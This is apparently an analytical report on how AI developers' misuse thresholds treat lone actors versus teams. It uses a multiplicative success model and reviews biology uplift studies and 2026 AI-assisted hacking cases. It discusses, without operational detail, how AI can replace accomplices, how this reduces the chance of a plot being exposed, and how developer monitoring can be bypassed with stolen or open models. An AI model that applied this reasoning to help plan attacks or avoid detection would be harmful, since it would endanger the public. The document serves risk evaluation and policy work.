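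Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of that model's system card, agrees with the decision but asks what higher score would have changed it. He also doubts that Anthropic's methods would show in advance when a model will cross the threshold. His question about the score is hard to answer without a success rate. In the exercise he quotes, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but nobody outside the company can say whether a 5 would have been enough to change the decision.

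### Teams as users and teams as yardsticks

"Team" can mean the people an AI helps or the people whose work it has to match. In CB-2, the AI helps a team and is compared with one specialist. In the thresholds for automated research, the team is only the standard of comparison, as in Google's reference to "any team of researchers" at the company.

The effect of team size depends on whether the team is the one the AI is measured against or the one using it. Measuring the AI against a larger team makes a threshold harder to cross because the AI has to do more. A larger team of users may make it easier to cross, since the users bring more skills of their own. Anthropic's "large, top-tier teams of human researchers" refers to the team the AI is measured against, not to the attackers, and an AI that could replace such a team might have a single user.

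Yardstick thresholds are easier to test. Google can use its own rate of progress as evidence because it doesn't expect anyone else to put much more effort into AI research than it does. For misuse, it has to allow for outsiders who try harder than its testers to draw out a model's abilities. Anthropic's CoBench test gives a model the company's code, logs and messages as they stood on a past date, and the model has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Nobody has a comparable archive of attackers' work from which to build a misuse test. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85% on CoBench, and Mythos 5.1 scored less.

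The research thresholds also limit what the substitute may cost, but the weapons thresholds don't, even though a lone person might not be able to pay for a substitute that a rich team could afford.

A model that is far from able to replace a good team can still greatly increase what one person can do. Suppose a project has ten areas of work, all of which must go well, and an AI has a 95% chance of success in nine of them but only 20% in the tenth. Alone, it would succeed about 13% of the time. If a person with an 80% chance in the tenth area takes over that area, the chance of overall success rises to about 50%. A developer that considered only whether its model could replace a whole team would overlook how much it could help this person.

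### A formula in which every area has to go well

This arithmetic follows an idea from the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 paper "The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development". The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Kremer described production as a series of tasks in which a bad mistake in any one can ruin the result, so the quality of the tasks multiplies instead of adding up.

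To apply this to team size, suppose a project has four areas of work and succeeds only if all four go well. Each team member specializes in a different area. An area has a 0.8 chance of going well if the team has a specialist in it and 0.2 if not. These numbers are invented to show the effect of each assumption.

A team of *n* people then succeeds with probability 0.8ⁿ × 0.2⁴⁻ⁿ. For a lone person, that is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.0064. Each added specialist replaces a 0.2 with a 0.8, which makes success four times as likely, and the full team of four succeeds with probability 0.4096.

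Suppose an AI raises every area without a specialist from 0.2 to a higher level, *a*. The team's chance of success becomes 0.8ⁿ × *a*⁴⁻ⁿ. The table shows this chance with a mediocre AI (*a* = 0.5) and with one as good as a human specialist (*a* = 0.8).

| Team size | Chance without AI | Chance with AI at 0.5 | Gain | Ratio | Chance with AI at 0.8 | Gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
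| 1 | 0.0064 | 0.1000 | 0.094 | 15.6 | 0.4096 | 0.403 | 64 |
| 2 | 0.0256 | 0.1600 | 0.134 | 6.25 | 0.4096 | 0.384 | 16 |
| 3 | 0.1024 | 0.2560 | 0.154 | 2.5 | 0.4096 | 0.307 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.4096 | 0.4096 | 0 | 1 | 0.4096 | 0 | 1 |

With the mediocre AI, the team of three gains the most in absolute terms because it needs the AI in only one area and already has the other three covered. The lone person needs the AI in three areas, and an AI with a 50% chance of success in each has only a 12.5% chance of succeeding in all three.

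With the better AI, every team reaches 0.4096, so the lone person, who started lowest, gains most. The team of three gains most when *a* is below 0.6, the pair when it is between 0.6 and about 0.76, and the lone person when it is higher. A developer that found small teams gaining most from this year's model could not assume the same about next year's.

Real models give specialist-level help in some areas and poor help in others. Suppose the AI reaches 0.8 in one area and does nothing for the rest. If a team of three lacks only a specialist in that area, its chance of success rises from 0.10 to 0.41, which is the kind of case CB-2 describes. For a lone person who also lacks two other specialists, the chance rises from 0.006 to 0.026, so they still fail more than 97% of the time even though the AI has fully replaced one specialist.

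### Difference or ratio

Uplift can mean the difference between the chances of success with and without AI, or their ratio. With AI at 0.5, the lone person gains the least of the first three teams by difference (0.094) and the most by ratio (15.6 times), while the team of three gains the most by difference and the least by ratio.

The choice between measuring uplift as a difference or as a ratio would decide which team reaches a threshold first. Suppose one developer requires a gain of ten percentage points and another requires a ratio of 2.8, which Anthropic once used for average scores in a planning trial. The table shows how good the AI would have to be in each case.

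| Team size | AI level that adds 10 percentage points | AI level that gives a ratio of 2.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 4 | None | None |

The developer that uses a ratio could react to an AI barely better than no AI, because raising three areas from 0.20 to 0.28 makes a lone person 2.8 times as likely to succeed, even though that person's chance would still be under 2%. The developer that uses a difference would react first to a team of three, and to the lone person only once the AI was much better.

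The difference in success probability is the better guide to harm. If one success would kill 1,000 people, a gain of 0.094 adds 94 expected deaths per attempt, and a gain of 0.154 adds 154. Total expected deaths also depend on how many teams of each size there are.

In this formula, multiplying the ratios for each area gives the ratio for the whole project: 2.5 for the team of three, 2.5 × 2.5 for the pair, and 2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5 for the lone person. This makes ratios practical, because testers could measure AI's help in each area separately, which is cheaper and safer than testing a whole project, and combine the results without knowing how good the team's own specialists are.

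But ratios are misleading when the starting chance is tiny. If the project had eight areas instead of four, an AI at 0.5 would make a lone person about 610 times as likely to succeed, yet that person's chance would still be only 0.6%. Ratios also fail when the starting chance is high. A team that already succeeds more than about 36% of the time cannot become 2.8 times as likely to succeed, so a threshold based on that ratio would exclude the most capable teams.

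A ratio can also depend heavily on the time limit. In a recent exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted by Mowshowitz, 13 of the 16 participants in one scenario said that they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. If they were right, their ratio over 16 hours was close to infinite. But graders estimated that people could have reproduced the submissions without the model in 15 working days, so over a month the ratio might have been close to one. For an attacker who is in no hurry, the model mainly saves time. A developer could avoid much of this problem by publishing the time limit and the chances of success with and without the model, so that readers can calculate either a difference or a ratio.

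### Adding the risk of discovery

So far, extra people have brought only benefits. Now suppose each member independently has a 0.2 chance of exposing the plot, through carelessness, a confession or bad luck, and that exposure ends it. A team of *n* avoids exposure with probability 0.8ⁿ, so its chance of success becomes 0.8ⁿ × *a*⁴⁻ⁿ × 0.8ⁿ.

| Team size | No AI | AI at 0.5 | AI at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
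| 1 | 0.005 | 0.080 | 0.328 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.102 | 0.262 |
| 3 | 0.052 | 0.131 | 0.210 |
| 4 | 0.168 | 0.168 | 0.168 |

Without AI, the full team is still by far the best choice, because each specialist quadruples the chance of success, while the loss of secrecy lowers it by only a fifth. With AI at 0.8, the order reverses, and a lone person with the AI (0.33) does almost twice as well as four specialists without it (0.17).

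The AI doesn't have to be as good as a human for this to happen. Recruiting a specialist replaces *a* with 0.8 in one area but also multiplies the total by 0.8 for the added risk, so it is worthwhile only if the AI is below 0.64 in that area. Between 0.64 and 0.8, the AI is less capable than the specialist, but a conspirator should still prefer it because it can't go to the police.

The risk of discovery also changes who gains most from a mediocre AI. With AI at 0.5, the pair now gains the most, at 0.086, compared with 0.079 for the team of three and 0.075 for the lone person. The ratios don't change, because a given team faces the same risk with and without the AI, so a developer that measured only ratios would miss the effect of this risk.

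These results depend on the assumed risk of 0.2 per member, for which there is no good evidence, and the START data on terrorist plots are too limited to provide an estimate. If the risk were only 0.05 per member, recruiting would remain worthwhile until the AI reached 0.76. The risks are probably not independent either, since one arrest can expose everyone. Some risks, such as that of buying unusual equipment, also don't depend on team size.

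Using the AI can expose the plot, because developers monitor conversations and can ban or report users. In this calculation, if a developer caught just under half of the people working alone who used its model this way, their chance of success would fall from 0.33 to 0.17, the same as for the four specialists without AI. Monitoring therefore restores a risk of exposure that working alone removes, but it doesn't work against someone who runs a stolen or freely downloadable model.

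### Where the assumptions fail

The most important assumption is that the AI's success in one area is independent of its success in the others. If the AI instead handled every uncovered area perfectly in half of all projects and failed in all of them in the other half, its average in each area would still be 0.5, but the lone person would succeed 40% of the time instead of 10%, the pair 32% and the team of three about 26%. Leaving discovery aside again, the lone person's gain would go from the smallest of the three to the largest.

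There are reasons to expect an AI collaborator's failures in different areas of a project to be somewhat linked. Mythos 5.1's overconfidence affected many parts of its work, and the model kept returning to the same design. If failures in every area have the same cause, a project that avoids it in one area is likely to avoid it in the others. But if a model is always good at logistics and always bad at new ideas, it would hold back any person or team that can't supply the ideas themselves, and a lone person is more likely than a team to be in that position.

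Physical work is the other large gap. Suppose one of the four areas is practical laboratory work, where the AI gives no help, and the AI matches a specialist in the other three. Someone working alone then has a 0.41 chance of success if they have practical skill, but only 0.10 if they specialize in another area, so the person's background matters more than whether they work alone. With the risk of discovery included, the person without practical skill has a 0.08 chance alone and a 0.26 chance after recruiting someone who has it. For that person, a good AI reduces the best team size from four to two.

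Under the formula, the full team also gains nothing from AI, because it already has a specialist in every area. This is unrealistic, since biologists who tested Mythos 5.1 said it saved experts time, and testers of Mythos 5 said it multiplied the speed and breadth of expert research. If AI raised specialists from 0.8 to 0.9 and uncovered areas to 0.5, the gains would be 0.11, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.25 for teams of one to four. The full team would then gain more than twice as much as the lone person.

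Anthropic's finding that its model gave more help to users with more expertise supports the same conclusion. A team with three specialists probably asks better questions about the fourth area than a lone person does, and is more likely to notice a strange answer. The AI's level would then rise with team size instead of being the same for everyone.

The formula also allows only one attempt in each area. If people can tell when something has failed and try once more, an area at 0.5 rises to 0.75, and the lone person with the mediocre AI rises from 0.10 to about 0.41. Without AI, the same person rises only from 0.006 to about 0.045. A second attempt helps only someone who notices the first failure, so the adviser's weakness matters here too.

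Finally, the formula omits coordination failures. Suppose each pair of members has a 5% chance of a misunderstanding that ruins the project. Four people form six pairs, so the full team's chance of success falls from 0.41 to 0.30, while a lone person's stays the same. If an AI coordinator cut the risk to 1% per pair, the full team's chance would rise to 0.39. The full team would therefore gain about eight percentage points from AI, although it is the only team with no gain in the missing-specialist calculation.

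Even with these changes, better AI still favors smaller teams when it replaces missing specialists, but a lone person may not gain the most. For that to happen, the AI must be close to specialist level in nearly every area the person lacks, or its failures must be strongly correlated. The person must also be able to do the remaining physical work.

### Compared with whom?

A lone person with AI at 0.5 has a 10% chance of success, compared with 0.6% for the same person without AI and 41% for a team of four human specialists. The AI makes the person about fifteen times as likely to succeed as they would be without it, but about a quarter as likely as the team.

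The right comparison for deciding on safeguards is usually between what a person can do with the model and what the same person can do without it, because safeguards can remove only what the model adds. OpenAI makes this kind of comparison when it requires that a harm be "net new" for the same threat actor. A developer that compared its model only with a human team could call the model harmless because one person using it still does worse than four experts, even if the model helps that person.

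The comparison with a team can show whether the team has become unnecessary. That matters to police and intelligence agencies, which often catch conspirators through their contacts with each other. The comparison can also cause false alarm, because an AI that replaces three people the user could easily have hired saves money and trouble but may add little danger.

Both comparisons depend on what the person would have done without AI, which isn't necessarily to work alone. Suppose the lone person had a 1 in 20 chance of finding three willing specialists. The chance of success without AI is then 0.05 × 0.4096 + 0.95 × 0.0064, or about 0.027. With AI at 0.5 and the same chance of recruiting, it is about 0.115. Compared with having no chance of recruiting, the difference AI makes falls only from 0.094 to 0.089, but the ratio falls from 15.6 to 4.3. A small chance of recruiting can therefore shrink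 a large ratio, which is another reason to be careful with ratios when the starting chance is low.

Anthropic uses both comparisons in CB-2. It compares the model with the specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit, and it compares the team using the model with the same team using only the AI of 2023. This works because world-leading specialists are so scarce that the team would probably fail to recruit one, which means nearly everything the model contributes is new. It would work less well for common skills. Almost anyone can hire a programmer, so a model that replaces one adds less danger than a model that replaces one of a few hundred specialists, unless hiring the programmer would have revealed the plan.

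## Experiments with individuals and teams

The formula in the last section used invented numbers, so it can't show whether real models help a lone person more than a small team. Experiments could show this, but most researchers have tested only one size of actor at a time. The most direct comparison of people working alone and together comes from an experiment at a consumer goods company. The biology studies below each used individuals, pairs or groups of three, and none randomly assigned people to work alone or in a team.

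### Generalists and specialists in teams of two

The closest evidence on replacing a specialist comes from an exercise that Anthropic described in June 2026, when it released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Six teams used Mythos 5, and each had 16 hours to design a way of protecting crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. The task was beneficial, but it called for the kind of expertise that a weapons program might lack. Each team consisted of a biologist with a PhD and an expert in using language models. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, including two world-leading experts on the disease in question, and the other three were general microbiologists.

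Independent experts graded the plans. Two of the three generalist teams scored higher than all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI tools, with an average of 72.5.

Anthropic considered this the strongest sign from any single test that the model might meet CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. It thought access to the model seemed to have "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge". But no team worked without the model, so nobody knows how far ahead the specialists would have been without it. There were also only six teams, and if the ranking were pure luck, generalists would take the top two places one time in five (3/6 × 2/5). Anthropic gave the ranking but not the scores, so the gap between the teams could have been wide or trivial.

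The estimate of time saved also depends on the number of people. Two people working for 16 hours each put in 32 hours, or four eight-hour days. The model cut the labor by a factor of about 18 if the graders' estimate of 72.5 days was for one person, or about 36 if it was for a pair.

No biologist worked without a partner, either. Anthropic says that getting the best scientific work out of a model still takes substantial expertise in both science and language models, and often several attempts. The partner may therefore have contributed a lot, and a lone generalist might have done much worse.

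Anthropic ran two other exercises on the same model. In one, five three-person teams with mixed skills planned catastrophic biological scenarios. The teams reported that the model gave moderate to high help with most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. In the other, ten chemists with PhDs worked alone on a novel chemical threat, seven with the model and three with only the internet. Those with the model did significantly better than the others. The same system card thus covers individuals, pairs and teams of three, but the tasks and the participants' expertise differed too much for the results to show the effect of size.

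Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, mainly because its ideas were weak and its strategic judgment was poor. Anthropic also gave less weight to short exercises in general, because it has found that models tend to do worse in real work than on well-defined tests.

An outside review of the public evidence on the later Mythos 5.1 agreed that this model probably falls short as well. However, the reviewers criticized the decision for relying heavily on the subjective judgments of perhaps fewer than ten experts, and noted that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of its chemical and biological evidence. They also suspected that one automated test had given the model too little computing power to show its full ability. A larger panel would also help with the question of group size, because ten experts are too few to split into individuals, pairs and larger teams and get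 a useful answer for each.

### Individuals and pairs at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at Procter & Gamble that varied the number of people working together. Its later journal version covers 791 professionals, who took part in one-day online workshops between May and July 2024. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, and with or without a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side.

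Everyone worked on real problems from their own part of the business, such as developing ideas for new products or packaging. Experts scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI. The table shows average quality relative to individuals without AI, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread).

| Condition | Proposals | Average quality | Chance of a top-10% proposal |
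|---|---|---|---|
| Individual without AI | 154 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Pair without AI | 115 | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| Individual with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 15.0% |

Individuals with AI did about as well on average as pairs without it, which is the experiment's best-known result. But the uplift from AI was larger for individuals (0.37 standard deviations) than for pairs (about 0.15). As a rough guide, the researchers suggest that about 60% of the individuals' gain came from AI doing what a colleague would have done, since pairs did not share that part of the gain.

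The order reverses for top-10% proposals. AI raised the chance of producing one by about 2 percentage points for individuals and 5.5 points for pairs. This chance may be the more relevant measure for weapons, where a slightly better average plan matters less than the rare plan that works. However, neither gain for pairs is statistically significant (p = 0.24 for average quality and p = 0.19 for top-10% proposals).

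Two smaller results concern novices and error-checking. Among employees who seldom worked on new products, working in pairs without AI raised quality by only 0.02 standard deviations, while working alone with AI raised it by 0.32. Two people who lacked the same experience apparently couldn't supply it to each other, though the estimate for pairs is very imprecise. Participants also had to choose the best of their own five initial ideas. AI improved the ideas, but pairs without AI chose correctly about half the time, compared with about 37% for people using AI, whether alone or in pairs.

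Findings about product design may not apply to weapons, for several reasons. A product proposal can score well despite a weak section, whereas one mistake can make a weapons project fail completely, as the O-ring formula assumes. The participants at Procter & Gamble didn't have to build anything, keep a secret or work together for a year. They were also professionals who had been at the company for about ten to twelve years on average and were working on problems they knew. The researchers add that most of the partners barely knew each other, that larger teams might behave differently, and that the results reflect one model at one time. GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, which could have helped either individuals or pairs more.

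*Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams* (2024) describes an experiment with larger teams, in which 435 people, mostly working professionals, were divided into 122 teams of three to five. Some teams had no AI, some shared one ChatGPT account, and others had an account for each member. No one worked alone, so the experiment can show how AI changes a team's work but not whether one person could replace the team. The difference between shared and separate access matters for misuse tests, because giving five people one chat window between them is not a fair test of what five people with AI can do.

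### Two early biology studies

In early 2024, two studies of planning for biological attacks used different units of analysis and reached slightly different conclusions. In the RAND study *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) organized researchers into cells of three. The suggested mix was a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone with experience of language models. Twelve such cells each had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to plan an attack in one of four scenarios. Four had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two language models from summer 2023.

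Experts rated the plans' viability from 1 to 9. Cells with a model averaged 3.30 and cells without one averaged 3.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). The published statistics imply a margin of error of about one point either way, so an improvement of up to about 0.8 points could have gone unnoticed. No plan was good enough to be the basis for an effective attack.

Three extra cells, all with access to a model, had different mixes of skills from the others. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third was highly experienced with language models but had no background in biology or operations. It scored 5.24, the highest of all fifteen cells, but fewer experts graded it, and its score did not go through the discussion stage that lowered the others by more than half a point on average. The researchers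 attributed its success to careful reading of the scientific literature, not to the model.

Cells of the same size scored from 1.25 to 5.24, a far wider range than the difference between cells with and without a model. Mouton and colleagues concluded that a team's composition seemed to matter more than its access to AI. A threshold that specified only "three people" would cover all of these cells.

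The second study, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), tested 100 people working individually. Half were biologists with PhDs, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Each had up to five hours to answer questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, using either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. Accuracy was higher with GPT-4, by 0.88 points out of 10 for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

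OpenAI listed "individuals rather than groups" among the study's limitations, and suggested that this might help explain why its conclusion differed from RAND's. That is possible, but the studies differed in other ways too. OpenAI's experts used a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while one of RAND's two models refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to the internet. A RAND cell also had up to 240 hours of labor, compared with five for each of OpenAI's participants. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both studies were so limited that they were more useful for shaping later research than as definitive findings. That is even more true now, because the models they tested are about three years old.

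### Novices working alone in 2026

In the largest laboratory study of novices, participants worked with real equipment instead of writing answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which the research organization Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. Each had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that used harmless materials and together resembled the work of producing a virus. About half had only the internet, while the rest also had the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without their safety filters.

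The researchers tried to keep participants from getting human help by blocking email and messaging and by letting them read online forums but not post questions. Staff gave safety training but no technical instruction.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference far from statistically significant. AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059). The researchers also tracked 22 steps across the later four tasks, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. In a pooled analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

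So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could have missed a substantial effect. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the observed rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The result also depends on how well novices can use a model alone. Participants had four hours of training, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image to it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Each biologist in Anthropic's tabletop exercise had a partner dedicated to using the model. A novice with such a partner might have gained more in the laboratory, but the experiment would then have tested a team of two instead of an individual.

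The results are very different for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study of 57 novices who answered biology questions or did programming tasks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that compares uplift studies, reports that access to AI made those novices 4.16 times as accurate. A model can therefore greatly improve a lone novice's written work without clearly improving a similar person's results in the laboratory.

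Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, also ran their own study. They report on 527 "red teams", each of which was one person writing one plan, though a reader who saw only the summary could mistake this for evidence about groups. The chemical, biological and radiological scenarios involved a lone attacker with $7,500, and the nuclear scenario involved a smuggler with $75,000.

Some participants planned with only a search engine, some had the model from the start, and others wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model's help the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with. The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least a tenth of the rating scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. They found material uplift for radiological weapons but not for the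 other three types. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and when the researchers repeated the test, the uplift was no longer material.

Gupta and colleagues excluded anyone with a completed degree in the relevant field, so the participants were less skilled than the science graduates in Anthropic's known-weapons threshold. The researchers judged whether plans were reliable enough by comparing them with past plots. About 26% of the biological plots in their database led to the use of a weapon, while technical experts gave the model-assisted plans a 7% chance of getting that far. The database covers organizations as well as lone attackers, so a lone planner was held to a success rate that included the results of larger groups.

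The table compares the main biology studies. The last column lists the actor descriptions that each one can help to interpret.

| Study | Actor tested | Could participants collaborate? | Labor per actor | Result | Relevant description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, crop exercise | A biologist and a language-model expert | Yes, in pairs | 32 hours | Two of three generalist pairs beat every specialist pair | "a well-resourced team" |
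| Mouton and colleagues | Three people with mixed skills | Yes, within each cell | Up to 240 hours | No significant difference | "relatively small teams" |
| OpenAI | One student or one expert | No | Up to 5 hours | Small gains, not significant | "novice" actors, "an expert" |
| Hong and colleagues | One novice | No | 156 hours | No significant difference in core tasks | "individuals" with basic backgrounds, "novice" actors |
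| Gupta and colleagues | One non-expert | No, one plan each | 6 to 10 hours | Material uplift for radiological weapons only | "low to medium resourced actors", if they work alone |

Hours worked vary even more than head count in these studies. One novice in the Active Site trial worked almost five times as long as both members of one of Anthropic's pairs combined, so comparing them only by head count would be misleading.

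### From lone people to groups

The Active Site result may suggest that a model from mid-2025 did not help individuals with basic backgrounds carry out the core tasks. If a threshold includes groups, the developer also needs to know what groups could do, and the figures for individuals are consistent with very different levels of group performance.

In the simplest case, a group is five people who work separately, and only one of them needs to succeed. If each has a probability *p* of success, the group's probability is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵. The table applies this formula to two results from the trial. The last row uses the upper end of the researchers' 95% confidence interval for the core tasks, at which AI would make a lone person 2.62 times as likely to succeed.

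| Figures used | One person without AI | One person with AI | Gain (points) | Five people without AI | Five people with AI | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells, as observed | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.5 | 98.2% | 99.7% | 1.5 |
| Core tasks, as observed | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 28.9% | 23.4% | −5.5 |
| Core tasks, upper end of the interval | 6.6% | 17.3% | 10.7 | 28.9% | 61.3% | 32.4 |

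At that upper end, the gain for a group of five is 32 percentage points, three times the gain for one person. The trial can't rule this out, even though its main result was no significant difference. For the easier task, however, a clear gain for individuals almost disappears for groups, because a group of five would nearly always include someone who succeeded without AI.

A real group could do worse or better than this one. Members who fail for the same reason would add little to each other's chances. But a group could give each of the three core tasks to a different member, whereas one person had to complete all three to count as a success in the trial. Members could also show each other what worked, which the trial's rules prevented. AI might add less to such a group because the members already help each other, or more because they can use its advice on several tasks at once.

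A developer that wants to conclude from a null result with individuals that a model is below a threshold for groups would need further evidence. It could show that extra people wouldn't remove the obstacle that stopped the individuals, such as a lack of equipment that no amount of labor can replace. Or it could test groups directly, but that takes many more participants because each group counts as one result. The 153 people in the Active Site trial would make only about 30 groups of five, and repeating the trial with 153 groups would take 765 people.

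### From teams to lone people

A team's success is weak evidence that one person could do the same. In Anthropic's crop exercise, the biologist might have gotten much less out of Mythos 5 without the language-model expert, who in turn might not have noticed the model's errors without the biologist. The exercise can't show whose absence would hurt the team's performance more.

In the Procter & Gamble experiment, testing only pairs would have underestimated how much AI improved an individual's average proposal, but might have overestimated how much it raised an individual's chance of producing an outstanding one.

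Failure by teams is more informative, because one member with the same model and deadline would probably not have done better alone. All five of Anthropic's three-person teams produced plans with critical gaps, and none of RAND's fifteen cells produced a satisfactory plan. These findings apply only to planning with those models and time limits. A plan may also involve people other than those who wrote it. One of RAND's cells avoided some of the hardest biology by planning to outsource part of the work, and Gupta and colleagues asked people planning alone to include the human help they would need.

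A direct test would randomly assign people with similar backgrounds to work alone or in groups of, say, three, and give half of each access to a model. Researchers would also have to decide whether to equalize hours per person or total hours. Giving everyone 100 hours is realistic and closer to the question behind a capability threshold, but a group of three would then have 300 hours of labor, which mixes the effect of teamwork with that of extra work. Giving the lone person 300 hours would isolate the effect of working together and show whether a patient individual could make up for having no colleagues.

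## Cyber operations by individuals and small groups using AI

Real attackers choose their own goals, tools and colleagues, so records of misuse can provide evidence that experiments can't. AI companies and security firms published many such records about hacking in 2026. Several describe one person or a few people doing what investigators believe would once have taken a much larger team. The evidence that AI did much of the work is good, but the evidence about how many people took part is weaker, and the size of the larger team is only an estimate.

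### Anthropic's cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table covers five of the hacking cases.

| Operation | People, so far as known | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Political attacks on European parties, media and think tanks | One French speaker | Internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
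| Espionage consistent with Russian state interests | More than one | More than 20 organizations targeted |
| Espionage by Chinese speakers, probably in Changsha | Several, including two undergraduates | About 50 organizations targeted |
| Extortion by suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters criminal group | Several separate operators, total unknown | Data from about 200 organizations taken through one software company |
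| Attacks on AI companies for money and access | A Russian-speaking "actor", number of people not stated | About 30 companies attacked in about four days |

Only the first case clearly involves a lone person, though Anthropic's heading for it is the plural "Hacktivists". This person also used tens of millions of stolen records to build a database where users could search by name for people linked to a political movement.

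Anthropic defines uplift in these cases as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it, and considers speed, scale and depth. In one of the extortion cases, the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. But there is no figure for how long the same attackers would have taken without AI, so the three hours don't show how much AI sped up the attack.

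The definition also leaves out how many people an attack requires. If AI let one person do the same damage that six people used to do, at the same pace, the uplift would be zero by this definition. Yet many more people could then carry out such an attack, because they would no longer need five accomplices.

### Has the gap with state hackers narrowed?

Anthropic claims that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individuals. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* goes slightly further, reporting that AI has removed the "skill advantage" of state hackers. Labor and tools are easier to replace than skill, which includes knowing what to do when the usual approach fails. But Anthropic comes close to the stronger claim when it writes that intent now distinguishes criminals from state hackers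 more than sophistication does.

Anthropic's cases can't show that AI has narrowed the gap between lone hackers and state teams, because they don't show how wide the gap was before AI. The state hackers in these cases used AI too. Suppose a state team could break into 40 organizations a year without AI and 100 with it, and a lone hacker could break into 2 without AI and 30 with it. The ratio between them would fall from 20 to about 3, but the difference would grow from 38 organizations to 70, so the gap could fairly be called narrower or wider.

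AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) reports a clearer limit on what AI does for less skilled attackers. It describes a Russian-speaking "individual or small group" that broke into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries between January 11 and February 18, or about 15 a day. Some of the devices belonged to the same organization. AWS thinks the campaign would previously have taken a significantly larger and more skilled team.

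The attackers had low to medium skill and relied on at least two commercial AI services. They seriously damaged several organizations, including by stealing complete sets of login credentials, but largely failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks. They struggled to adapt the AI's plan when it didn't fit what they found, and they abandoned well-defended targets for easier ones. AI gave them much more labor and some programming ability, but it did not adequately replace the help of an experienced colleague.

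This limit doesn't apply equally to all cases. The French-speaking attacker used AI to exploit a previously undocumented software flaw against at least four websites, which suggests that AI provided more than extra labor. The attacker's prior skill level is unknown.

### Technical skill and risk

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied a much larger set of cases, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched the users' actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 based on the user's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact.

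Guru and colleagues removed technical skill from the score before testing whether it predicted the rest. The correlation was only 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation (0.28²). The number of techniques an account used was an equally poor predictor. The median account used AI for 16 techniques, which they say might have indicated a well-resourced operation five years ago. The highest-scoring attackers, a suspected state-sponsored group, used 30, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many. The group stood out because its AI carried out many stages of the attack by itself.

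The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of this increase.

How the accounts were chosen may also partly explain the weak correlation. Anthropic can notice an account because its user is highly skilled or because the activity is obviously dangerous. In a sample with both kinds of account, skill and risk will look less closely related than they are among attackers in general. The most skilled attackers may also have avoided detection. The score measures how much concern an account deserves, so a high score doesn't mean that an attack succeeded.

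The number of people involved might be a good guide to risk even if their skill is a poor one. The study can't test this because it counts accounts and has no data on how many people used each one.

### How investigators infer the number of people

Investigators seldom see the people behind a cyber operation, so they estimate how many there are from traces such as languages, nicknames, accounts and the amount of work done. The amount of work used to be quite informative, because one person could write only so much software in a month.

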